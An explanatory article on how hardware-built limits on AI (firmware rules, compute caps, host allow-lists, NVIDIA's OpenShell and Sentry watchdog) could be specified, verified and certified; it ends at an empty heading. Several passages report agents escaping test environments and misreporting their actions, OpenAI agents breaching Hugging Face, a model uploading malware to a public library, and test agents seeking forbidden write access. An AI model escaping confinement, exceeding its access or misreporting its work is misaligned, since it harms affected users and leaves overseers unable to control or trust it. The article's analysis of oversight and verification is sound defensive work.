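# Independent verification and certification of behavioural limits built into AI hardware

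## What a limit built into AI hardware is, and who plays which part

A limit built into AI hardware restricts what an AI system, or the chip it runs on, can do. The chip or its firmware (the low-level software stored on it) enforces the limit, and the restricted system should be unable to change it. Many such limits are only proposals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that run a job only if a verifier has signed it in advance, and firmware that blocks any training run spread over more than sixteen graphics processors. Other proposals would slow data exchange between chips or let an authority switch a chip off. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found restrictions on data exchange in five, kill-switches in four, and caps on calculation speed or numerical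 precision in two.

A rule built into a chip is appealing because the chip can keep enforcing it when nobody is monitoring it. But the chip's designers know far more about it than the people who have to rely on it, and sometimes the designers also wrote the rule.

### How it differs from other restrictions

A chatbot that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent usually does so because its developer trained it to. The tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights can train the tendency away, and clever wording sometimes gets round it. A written policy binds people, but the machine runs the same when they break it. An ordinary software filter screens what goes into a model and what comes out, but it runs on computers whose administrators can turn it off. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software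 tools) might also turn it off if it got an administrator's password.

A built-in limit puts the restriction where the AI system cannot rewrite it. Sentry, part of NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform, applies this idea by monitoring agents from what NVIDIA (2026) calls "an isolated hardware security layer".

The line between a filter and a built-in limit is not sharp, because firmware is software too and its maker can usually replace it. A claim that a limit is "built in" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who cannot change it. For example, if a data centre's operator can loosen a limit from a settings page, the limit is built in for the AI agent but not for the operator.

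A chip can count operations, measure traffic and check which program it has been asked to run, but it can't detect the purpose of the work. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) compares this with nuclear inspection, where inspectors can detect the difference between uranium enriched for power stations and the more highly enriched uranium needed for weapons. In a data centre, they would find no physical trace that separates a permitted computation from a prohibited one. A cap on the amount of computation can therefore be built into hardware fairly directly, but a ban on "helping with weapons" cannot.

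### The parts inside the chip

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for the arithmetic that AI models need. The best-known accelerators are the graphics processors, or GPUs, that NVIDIA sells to data centres. Firmware starts the accelerator and controls its hardware. It runs below the operating system and the programs that the operator installs, which makes it a suitable place for a limit.

A chip can use two cryptographic tools, hashes and signing keys, to decide which firmware to accept. A hash is a short string of fixed length that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, and with a good modern formula nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash, so it serves as a fingerprint. A signing key is a secret number that its holder combines with the hash to produce a signature. Anyone with the matching public key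 can confirm that the signature came from that secret key and that the file has not changed since. A chip that stores the maker's public key can therefore reject firmware that the maker did not sign. The signature proves only that the maker approved the firmware, which could still contain a bug or a back door.

Some part of the chip has to do this checking, and nothing else on the chip checks that part. Engineers call it the root of trust. It is small, usually holds a secret key, and is what the device's other security claims depend on. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *roots of trust* gives one definition as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". An outsider does have to trust it, because no measurement inside the device can confirm that it is sound. Confidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the design documents and the factory.

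A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is an area of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including the owner's software. iPhones keep face-recognition data in one. A device with a secure enclave can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about its identity and the code or settings it is running.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, made the early case for putting such features into AI hardware so that outsiders could check developers' claims. The group came from AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the chip company Intel. They argued that AI companies had published plenty of ethics principles, but these were non-binding, and outsiders could seldom tell whether a company's actions matched them. They compared this with air travel, where passengers trust the technology, laws and institutions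 surrounding an aircraft manufacturer rather than its publicity about safety. They wanted AI developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements whose likely truth people can assess with evidence and argument.

Their hardware concerns were mostly theft and privacy. Secure enclaves existed on general-purpose processors, but AI work was moving to accelerators that lacked them. The slowdown and loss of accuracy from using an enclave looked acceptable in at least one small test they cited. Training an image-recognition network inside one took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data instead of 12.3, and the network finished at 90.8% accuracy instead of 92.4%. They recommended that industry and academia develop security features for accelerators. One guarantee they hoped for, that a model will never leave a particular chip, is already a built-in limit.

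*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, states that by January 2024 chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already had much of the functionality that on-chip rules would need. It adds that companies do not typically design the commercial versions to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that most designers of high-performance chips also appear to skip external red teaming, in which leading security experts attack a product to find its flaws. Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, so a serious one could mean replacing millions of chips.

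### Five roles

The rule-writer decides what the limit is. The mechanism-maker designs and builds the hardware or firmware that enforces it. The operator runs the hardware and may configure its rules. A verifier is anyone who checks a claim about the limit or the device. A certifier is a body that formally declares, after an evaluation, that the product meets a stated requirement. One organisation can hold several of these roles at once. The table shows a typical arrangement for three cases.

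| Role | Laboratory that designs its own chips and models | Chip vendor selling to operators | Government that mandates a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-writer | The laboratory | The operator, within what the product allows | The government |
| Mechanism-maker | The laboratory | The vendor | The vendor |
| Operator | The laboratory | The customer | Whoever buys the chip |
| Verifier | Its own staff, unless it admits an outsider | The customer, largely from the vendor's evidence | An agency or its inspectors |
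| Certifier | None, unless the laboratory invites one | An outside body, if buyers demand a certificate | A body that the government recognises |

Google comes close to the laboratory case. It designs accelerators and trains models, and CNAS notes that it uses on-chip mechanisms to verify remotely that the chips in its data centres are uncompromised. Google is checking its own chips for its own benefit. Companies like Google rarely own the factory that makes their chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, so the role of mechanism-maker often covers a designer and a separate manufacturer.

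When a vendor sells to operators, the operators may write the rules. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) describes NVIDIA's platform as a way to keep agents within limits set by the organisations that use them. The vendor still decides what kinds of rule an operator can express, and it normally holds the key used to sign the firmware.

The government's role is less clear-cut than the table suggests. CNAS proposed a security module that would make an exported chip's operation depend on a licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. Whoever renews the key could disable the chip by letting the key lapse. Governments and vendors may also work closely together. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests a defence contract under which NVIDIA would design verification hardware and the US government could compel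 it to prioritise the work. A foreign buyer might reasonably treat the company and the government as a single party. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) deliberately leaves open who sets the rules. In its design, an auxiliary chip called a guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and enforce rules set by anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

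### What an outsider has to establish

Suppose that one company has written a limit and built the chip that enforces it. A regulator, a customer or a rival wants to know whether to rely on it. That outsider must establish four separate things:

1. The rule is the right one.
2. The mechanism implements the rule.
3. This particular device contains that mechanism.
4. Nobody has changed it since.

Hardware tests cannot show whether sixteen processors per training run is a sensible limit, or whether the number of processors is worth limiting at all, because those are questions about the risks of AI. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), gives the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element cannot give confidence that the pot is electrically safe, however carefully the laboratory tests the cord. A company that writes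 its own rule for a hardware limit can likewise choose one that leaves out an important risk.

Even if sixteen is the right number, the firmware may count processors incorrectly. For example, it might count only those on the fast links inside one cabinet and miss two groups of sixteen that swap results over an ordinary network. Checking for this requires access to the design and code, and the freedom to run hostile tests. Formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a design has a stated property, can cover some components, but in 2020 Brundage and colleagues considered proof for the complete hardware base an ambitious goal. They also wanted to know who had access to the evidence behind existing proofs.

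Evidence that a design is sound does not show that the chip in a given rack matches the design. The factory may have departed from the drawings, a supplier may have substituted a part, or the operator may have loaded different firmware. The outsider therefore also needs evidence about that particular chip, and then about the thousands of others in the building.

A chip that passed in March may run different code in June, and the change may be legitimate. Petrie and colleagues would require regular firmware updates, for instance every three months, and would have the guarantee processor block any chip that missed one, because skipping updates leaves known security holes open. "Nobody has changed it" therefore has to mean that nobody has changed it except through a process the outsider accepted beforehand.

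Checking a limit is harder when the same party writes the rule and builds the mechanism. If a government writes the rule, people outside the vendor can check the chip against the text. If the vendor writes it, the text may stay private, or there may be no text apart from the code. The company can then present a fault as the rule. For example, if the firmware counts processors only within a cabinet, the company can say that the limit was always sixteen per cabinet, and nobody outside has grounds to contradict it. The company can also choose a rule that does little harm to its own business. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) raises a similar suspicion about large US laboratories, which are warning of AI risk while cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial edge. Its subject is legislation, which anyone can read, whereas firmware is seldom as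 public.

The overlap has an advantage, because engineers who know what a chip can measure are less likely to write a rule that the chip cannot enforce. This makes a workable limit more likely, but the outsider still has to check whether the company produced one.

### Verification, audit and certification

People use these three words almost interchangeably, but ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary shared by two international standards bodies, distinguishes them. It defines verification as "confirmation of truthfulness" through objective evidence that specified requirements have been fulfilled, and applies the term to claims about events that have already happened or results that already exist. It uses "validation" for claims about future use, where only plausibility can be confirmed. Under these definitions, "this chip ran the approved firmware on Tuesday" is a claim for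 verification, and "this chip will stop an oversized training run" is a claim for validation. Writers on AI, including Brundage and colleagues, use "verification" more loosely for both.

An audit is a process: the auditor gathers information about a product or an organisation and evaluates objectively how far it fulfils requirements that somebody fixed before the audit began. An audit can end in a list of failures. Certification is a formal statement by an independent body, following a review and a decision, that the product has met the requirements. It holds for a stated scope, and it does not by itself create a legal guarantee. Keeping it valid takes surveillance, in which the assessor repeats checks at intervals and the body that issued the statement can suspend or withdraw it. (ISO/IEC use "attestation" for the issuing of such a statement, which has nothing to do with the signed report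 that a device produces about itself.)

In a first-party assessment, the provider checks its own product. In a second-party assessment, the checker has a user's interest in the product, as a buyer does. In a third-party assessment, the checker is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. Only a third party can certify; a maker's statement that its own chip conforms is called a declaration. Accreditation is a third party's formal recognition that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial.

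Under these definitions, a consultant who inspects a chip on the maker's behalf and under the maker's control is still doing first-party work. ISO/IEC includes regulators who protect consumers among its examples of second parties, because they represent users' interests. A government that checks a limit it has mandated is probably a second party too, although the category fits only loosely when the limit is meant for export control, since the "user" is then the party being restricted.

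Evaluators paid by the companies they assess are harder to classify. California passed laws in September 2026 to set standards for independent verifiers of AI systems and to create a registry of evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports the objection of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the state assembly, that these evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, an evaluator becomes a first party if the company controls it, not merely because the two have a contract. An evaluator is therefore not really a third party if the company can choose the tests or suppress the result.

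## Writing a limit that can be checked

Nobody can judge whether a rule is the right one, or whether a chip implements it, until the rule is written precisely enough for a machine to apply. A hardware limit can be checked only if it is a condition on quantities the hardware can measure. Most limits start as ordinary sentences, so the rule-writer has to replace each term that has no matching measurement with one that does, which usually changes what the rule covers.

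### What hardware can and cannot observe

Ansari reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI accelerator, already has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and link traffic. Engineers added these counters for debugging, so they offer little protection against an operator who wants to falsify them. A network card can read the destination address on every packet of data. A chip can also test whether the machine at the other end of a connection holds a particular secret key by sending it a fresh random number to sign.

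Rules that expire need a clock that the operator can't set back. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) therefore lists accurate timekeeping as a requirement for the guarantee processor, the chip it proposes for enforcing rules.

Signal delay gives a rough check on location. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal is faster. If a chip answers a query from a server in Frankfurt within 4 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of Frankfurt. The operator can make the chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but can't make it seem closer. The check works only while the chip's secret key stays inside it, since anyone who extracted the key could answer from another machine near the server.

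Other facts have to be inferred. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power draw and network traffic. The operators in those tests were not trying to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against operators who are. Power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often they cause false alarms.

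A limit can't be checked if it depends on harm, intent or consent. Harm usually happens later and away from the hardware. Intent leaves no physical trace, as the comparison with nuclear inspection showed. A digital signature approving an action doesn't establish consent, because it proves only that somebody used the key. The key may be stolen, or its owner may have clicked "approve" without reading.

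### "The agent may contact only approved hosts"

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent for billing. The agent needs to reach the insurer's computers and the hospital's own database, and the hospital wants the network card in the agent's server to block all other hosts (computers that other computers can reach over a network).

The first difficulty is the word "agent". The card receives packets from the server and can't reliably identify which program produced them, so the limit has to cover the whole server, including any harmless programs running there. "Host" is also difficult, because people write names, such as the insurer's web address, but packets carry numerical addresses. A lookup service on the network translates between the two, and whoever controls it can point an approved name at a different machine. A program can also smuggle data out inside the name it looks up, so the lookup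 itself counts as contact. "Approved" requires a list, and the card needs a way to reject an outdated list if an attacker reinstalls it.

A checkable version might read as follows:

1. The list-owner signs a numbered list of addresses, each paired with a key. The card uses the highest-numbered list it has received.
2. The card sends packets only to addresses on that list. Until the machine at an address has proved that it holds the paired key, the card sends it only the standard messages that open a connection.
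3. The card drops every other packet, including name lookups.
4. The server has no other route to a network.

The card can enforce the first three conditions, but it can't detect a breach of the fourth, because a second network card or a wireless adapter would carry traffic that bypasses it. Somebody has to open the server to check for such hardware.

Even if a server met all four conditions, the agent could still do damage through an approved host. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was working in a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real public software library, where it stayed for less than an hour. Programmers often download code from such libraries, so an agent that writes software would probably have the library on its approved list. A rule against uploads would need to distinguish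 them from downloads, but on an encrypted connection the card can measure only how much data goes each way. An approved host might also pass messages on to an unapproved one.

### "No training run above 10^25 operations"

The figure comes from the EU's AI Act. Ansari explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (sums and multiplications on numbers with fractional parts), and gives its developer extra duties. Regulators rely on the totals that developers report. With a built-in limit, the hardware would count the operations itself and stop training at the threshold, replacing both the developer's report and the extra duties.

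If 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, together they perform 4 × 10^18 a second and reach a limit of 10^25 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Each chip's own counter is then at only 10^21. One chip working alone would need almost 800 years to reach the limit.

Capping every chip at 10^21 would not work. A developer could use 20,000 chips and finish with each of them at half the cap, while a chip that had spent a month on hundreds of small unrelated jobs would shut down. The condition has to apply to a sum:

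n₁(r) + n₂(r) + … + n_k(r) ≤ 10^25

Here r is a training run, k is the number of chips that worked on it, and nᵢ(r) is the number of operations that chip i performed for it. To count operations per run, the chips need a way to tell which run their work belongs to. One way is for each chip to sign a report containing its identity, the start and end times, the number of operations, and hashes of the model's weights before and after. If the starting hash in one report matches the final hash in an earlier one, the work continues the same run. Petrie and Aarne require authenticated communication between devices partly so that the devices can coordinate on workloads that span many accelerators.

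The identities and times prevent the simplest kind of double counting, in which a chip and its server both report the same work. Double counting is harder to prevent when models share a base model. Suppose that a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 operations and then makes two specialised versions, each with a further 10^24. Including the base model, each version took 7 × 10^24 operations. Adding the two totals gives 1.4 × 10^25, which is over the limit, but this counts the base model twice, and the chips performed only 8 × 10^24 operations. The rule-writer must decide whether the limit applies to each finished model or to the whole family. If it applies to the family, the rule must count the base model only once.

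It may also be unclear whether repeated work counts toward the limit. After a crash, the chips may redo several hours of training, and some training software recalculates intermediate results to save memory. A hardware counter includes all of this work, but an estimate based on the size of the model and the amount of training data may not. The hardware count is easier to check, but a developer who planned around the estimate could reach the limit sooner than expected.

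Limiting only "training" operations means relying on classifiers that mislabel about one job in twenty even when the operator is cooperating. The rule-writer could avoid this by counting every operation, but then a popular chatbot service that keeps the same 10,000 chips busy would also reach the limit in 29 days.

A compute limit can fail to serve its purpose even when the count is correct. Ansari notes that developers might get around compute thresholds by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. The new model starts from fresh weights, so no hash connects it to the old one and its count begins at zero. A fixed limit also becomes outdated. Ansari reports that the computation used for frontier systems has doubled about every six months, so a cap set at four times the largest current run would start to restrict the largest runs within about a year.

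### "Do no harm"

No hardware counter measures harm directly, so a rule-writer who wants to prevent it has to choose something measurable that tends to accompany it. The table lists some candidates.

| Proxy for "do no harm" | What the hardware checks | What the proxy misses |
|---|---|---|
| Contact only approved hosts | Addresses and keys | Damage done through an approved host |
| No training run above 10^25 operations | Joined operation counts | A smaller model that is dangerous |
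| A person approves each risky action | A signature made with that person's key | Approval under pressure, by mistake or with a stolen key |
| The chip runs only in certain countries | Signal delay or satellite position | A user abroad who sends requests over the network |
| The chip stops unless an authority renews its licence | The time and a signed licence | Anything that happens before the licence lapses |

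Even combined, the proxies allow some harmful actions. An agent on a licensed chip in an approved country, connected only to the hospital's database, could still enter a fatal dose in a patient's record. The proxies also block harmless work, such as a large training run for weather forecasting.

### Ethical rules written as logic

Some researchers have tried to give machines explicit ethical rules instead of proxies. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" for military robots, a separate component that would veto an attack unless it satisfied constraints encoded from the laws of war. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues built similar governors for civilian machines and proved some of their properties. Dennis and Fisher (2024) look back on several of these systems in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*.

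Their programs choose actions by applying explicit rules to stored "beliefs", which are data about the situation. This makes possible model checking, in which a computer explores every possible run of a system and searches for one that breaks a stated property. Model checkers often work on a simplified description of a program. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes how the group's tool instead checks the program itself, so the proof covers the code that will run.

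In one study, an uncrewed aircraft had to make an emergency landing. The researchers ranked four principles, starting with the most serious to violate: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage the aircraft and do not damage property. A planner then offered landing sites, each labelled with the principles that landing there would violate. The sites were a field with people in it, a field under power lines, an empty road and an empty field. The team checked every combination of available sites and showed, for example, that the aircraft would land on the road only if no empty field was available.

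The proof assumed that the labels were correct. If a camera misses people in long grass, the planner labels the field as empty and the aircraft lands on them without violating any proven property. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the system's designers also assumed that testing or verification had already made normal operation ethical, and used the ranking only in exceptional circumstances.

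A second study used Asimov's three laws of robotics as a test code, despite their well-known shortcomings. In its scenario, a person walks towards a dangerous spot, and a robot must choose where to intercept them. The checker fed the governor every possible ranking of two or three candidate actions under each law. It confirmed that the robot chose an action that violated the third law (protect yourself) only when every alternative violated the first (protect people) or second (obey orders). Dennis and Fisher stress that this shows the program follows the chosen ranking, not that the people affected would want it.

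Asking those people to approve the rules may not be enough either. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that ought to evacuate its occupants during a fire at night. They programmed it with the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology that, among other conditions, forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The model gave switched-on lights a value of −1, because they use electricity, and people's safety a value of +10. People needed light to see their way out, so the lighting counted as a bad consequence used as a means to their safety, and the house did not evacuate anyone. Each rule looks sensible by itself, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have missed the problem. The system's developers could not agree on how to fix it.

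A hardware limit should be written with a list of specific situations and the outcome each one should have, so that the rule can be checked against them. Checking the case "There is a fire, so the house evacuates" exposed a fault that reading the rules had not. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) attributes another method to Arkoudas and colleagues, which compares the machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's, but this requires someone to choose the ethicist.

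These methods depend on rules that a checker can read. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends that components with such rules make a system's executive decisions, so that people can verify them. A large language model has no such rules, and Dennis and Fisher accept that current methods may be unable to formally verify systems that learn their ethics from data. A proof could cover a small governor placed around the model, but the governor would still depend on the information from its sensors and labels. The properties being proved are often explicitly about beliefs. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives the example of proving that a robot will eventually believe it has reached its goal.

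### Can hardware be provably safe?

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes "provably compliant hardware", meaning hardware that provably meets a formal specification. A GPU of this kind would run a program only if it came with a proof that it obeys the GPU's rules. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy, and the paper cites a proof checker only 300 lines long. An untrusted AI could therefore write both the program and the proof, and people would need to understand only the specification and the checker.

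Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that nothing weaker than a proof is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Because computers have finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable hostile AI may well find. This argument is weaker in practice than it sounds, because engineers rarely know that no proof exists, only that they haven't found one, and a design without a known proof may still be safe.

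Several of their hardware examples set limits well within what a chip can observe: programs that expire on a certain date, chips that work only in certain places, and chips that need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens to keep running. When asked whether the project is premature while nobody can formalise "Don't harm humans", they answer that meeting easily specified goals, particularly in cybersecurity, would already bring large gains. But they also imagine a much more ambitious limit, on DNA synthesis machines that won't operate without a proof of safety.

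Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. For the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not cause the lander's software to fail. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so verifying the software does not address the other 80%.

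Harm to people is even harder to rule out by proof, because the proof would need a model of the people. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus does to a human body would require simulating both over years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also considers such modelling far beyond the state of the art, though he welcomes formally verified software.

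Tegmark and Omohundro recognise part of the problem. Their list of unsolved challenges includes bounding the error when a mathematical model stands in for a physical device, and building sensors whose readings people can trust. They also describe an attack in which somebody hides a capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction charges it a little at a time until it opens a back door. A proof about the chip's logic could be entirely correct and still miss this, because the logical design contains no stored charge. (Proofs about chip designs come up again with design review.)

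Tegmark and Omohundro later co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which sets out a family of related approaches. Nora Ammann, another co-author, answered critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She concedes that the guarantees concern a model of the world, but argues that the model can be inexact as long as its errors are all on the safe side. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. She would add a monitor that compares the model with incoming data and switches to a more cautious mode if the two don't match.

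A verifier could check the compute limit without trusting any operation counter by assuming that every chip has run at its maximum speed since it was switched on. If each of the 10,000 chips can physically perform at most 10^15 operations a second, the assumed total reaches 10^25 after a million seconds, or about 12 days, while the actual total would take 29 days. The developer loses more than half of the permitted computation, but the limit holds if the maximum speed, the number of chips and the clock are right.

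It is much less clear how to err on the safe side when modelling people. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked Ammann how anyone would construct such a model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. However, a commenter on Dickson's essay complained that he attacks broader claims than the proposals need. Proving that a synthesiser will not make listed pathogens is far easier than proving that no sequence it makes could hurt anyone.

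This narrower defence seems right for built-in limits. The host rule and the compute cap are conditions on packets, keys and counts, so engineers can model most of what matters, and the remaining assumptions are few enough to list and inspect. Checking a rule like "do no harm" would require models of bodies and minds that Dickson says nobody has.

The work is continuing at ARIA, a British government research funder, where Ammann directs the *Safeguarded AI* programme on mathematical assurance. The programme is putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. In the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to examine carefully. She adds that outsiders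 need good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in front of them.

### Who should write the specification?

A specification contains choices about acceptable risk, so it matters who writes it, even for a rule as technical as the host rule. Ammann's thesis is about how to make those choices in a way that the people they affect see as legitimate.

A vendor can write the text quickly and knows what its card can measure. But if the card lets name lookups through, the vendor can write a rule about "connections" that never mentions lookups, and a laboratory will then truthfully confirm that the card meets the rule. (In security certification, a vendor's text for one product is a security target, and a reusable text for a class of products is a protection profile.)

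A standards body includes several companies and some of their customers. A competitor whose card blocks lookups has good reason to object if a draft leaves them out, and buyers can compare products against a common text. But the vendors supply much of the expertise, and they may all prefer to omit a requirement that would be expensive for them. Committees are also slow, which matters more for a numerical cap that soon becomes outdated than for a rule about packets.

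If a draft is published for anyone to comment on, a stranger may notice the missing lookups. This works best if the author has to answer each comment, since otherwise the author can ignore objections. Attackers can read the draft too, but that risk is tolerable because outsiders can't check a limit whose wording is secret.

Outside reviewers can improve a written set of principles, but their review does not certify that a model obeys it. More than a dozen outsiders reviewed Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, according to the Harvard Gazette, including the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, a California judge and a Vatican official. The constitution is an 84-page statement of principles that the company uses in training, so it is not a built-in limit. Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank, said he would not claim that Claude follows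 it 100 percent of the time. The malware upload arguably broke one of the constitution's "hard constraints".

The hospital should write the list of hosts, because it knows which computers its billing depends on. Someone other than the card's vendor should write the four general conditions in a public draft, with the vendor's engineers advising on what the card can measure. As with the smart home, the text should also include test situations with required outcomes. In one, the agent asks for the address of an unlisted name, and the card must drop the query. In another, a machine at the insurer's address fails to prove that it holds the right key, and the card must send it no patient data.

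## How hardware enforces a limit

Once a limit is defined by things hardware can measure, a component has to check it and act on the result. Where that component sits determines who can interfere with it. NVIDIA puts it on a separate card, out of the AI agent's reach. Under licensing schemes, the chip stops or slows down unless an outside authority gives approval. A guarantee processor runs the check beside the AI chip, inside a sealed enclosure meant to keep out even the chip's owner.

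### A watchdog on a separate card

NVIDIA launched its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026, after several AI laboratories reported that agents had broken out of test environments. The platform has two main parts, OpenShell and Sentry. OpenShell is a program that confines each agent on the server where the agent runs. Sentry is a watchdog that runs on a BlueField-4, a network card with its own processor.

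The operator specifies which files, networks, tools, processes and credentials an agent may use. OpenShell turns these instructions into a policy and puts the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*, the agent can reach the network only through a supervisor program, which can also evaluate requests for more access. A program called a prover uses formal logic to check which permissions a policy actually grants.

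OpenShell can make finer distinctions than the network card in the hospital example. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes a policy that lets an agent read from an approved service but not write to it. The hospital could use such a policy to let its billing agent read patient records without changing them, which would prevent the fatal dose imagined earlier.

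But OpenShell shares a server with the agent, and an agent that found a flaw in the server's software might be able to switch OpenShell off. Sentry is meant to cover this case. An agent is a program that repeatedly asks an AI model what to do next. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin POD design, the program and the model run on different processors, and the BlueField-4 card sits on the only path between them. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* explains that Sentry analyses the traffic on this path and the agent's communication with outside services, and applies the operator's policy to both. If Sentry detects a violation, it can block the agent's access or cut its communications, which NVIDIA says takes milliseconds. An agent that loses contact with its model gets no further instructions, although a program it has already started might keep running.

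Operators can also add specialised AI models to monitor for unusual behaviour. These may catch things that nobody thought to write into the policy. But they also bring back some of the uncertainty that a built-in limit is supposed to remove, because what counts as a violation now depends on a trained model.

The summary at the top of the announcement by NVIDIA (2026), which the company's own Nemotron model generated, lists five principles:

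1. The policy should be verifiable.
2. Enforcement should be "out-of-band", meaning outside the system on which the agent runs.
3. The platform should control the agent's path to the model.
4. An agent's authority should increase with the visibility of its reasoning.
5. AI laboratories, the businesses that use agents and the hardware providers should share responsibility.

Tying an agent's authority to its visible reasoning could be risky, because that reasoning may be unreliable. According to the same announcement, some of the escaped agents misreported what they had done.

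The operator writes the rule here, while NVIDIA makes the mechanism and presumably holds the keys that sign the card's firmware. OpenShell is open source, so outsiders can read its code, but at the launch HotHardware found few details of how Sentry detects and contains an agent. NVIDIA calls Sentry's records "tamper-proof" because agents can't reach the card. An operator can reach it, however, and could loosen the policy or leave out Sentry, which is an optional part of the platform. A regulator would therefore have to trust both the operator and NVIDIA. NVIDIA also supplies both the processors that run the agents and the card that monitors them, an overlap that Hardwareluxx refers to in a headline meaning "NVIDIA watches NVIDIA".

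### Could it have stopped the Hugging Face breach?

During an evaluation in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models. In ITPro's *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack*, NVIDIA vice president Justin Boitano claims that NVIDIA's safety platform "could have stopped the breach if it was being used in frontier labs". NVIDIA has since bought Hugging Face, so he was speaking about both his company's own product and an attack on its subsidiary.

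No independent evaluation of this claim or of the platform appears to have been published. For Boitano to be right, OpenAI would have had to install the platform and write a policy that excluded Hugging Face, and the platform would have had to withstand the agents. Only the last condition is technical, and the public evidence on it comes from NVIDIA.

Biometric Update describes NVIDIA's test, in which "challenger" agents tried to get permission to write to a protected code repository. The test consisted of ten 30-minute sessions and two two-hour sessions. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions about the agents' proposals and wrongly approved one proposal that included permission to write. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository.

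The test supports having a fixed check behind an AI reviewer, because the check caught the reviewer's mistake. But nine hours of attempts at one target can't establish that breaches are rare. If the agents had a one-in-five chance of success in each session, they would still fail in all twelve about 7% of the time (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07). The reported results also cover OpenShell but not Sentry, the part that is supposed to work after an agent has escaped.

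OpenShell is early software, at version 0.1.0, but anyone can use it. Sentry is less mature. It is part of a reference design, an example system for others to build from, and at launch it ran only on NVIDIA's own servers. In October NVIDIA included both in the larger OpenShell Reference Architecture. According to the company's press release, reported in IT-Online's *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (2026), this design assigns AI models to NVIDIA's Rubin processors, agents to its Vera processors and enforcement to BlueField. OpenAI was not among the platform's backers in September, but NVIDIA now names it as one of the companies working with the new design. Two large European banks, BBVA and Santander, are exploring it.

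### A substitute for regulation?

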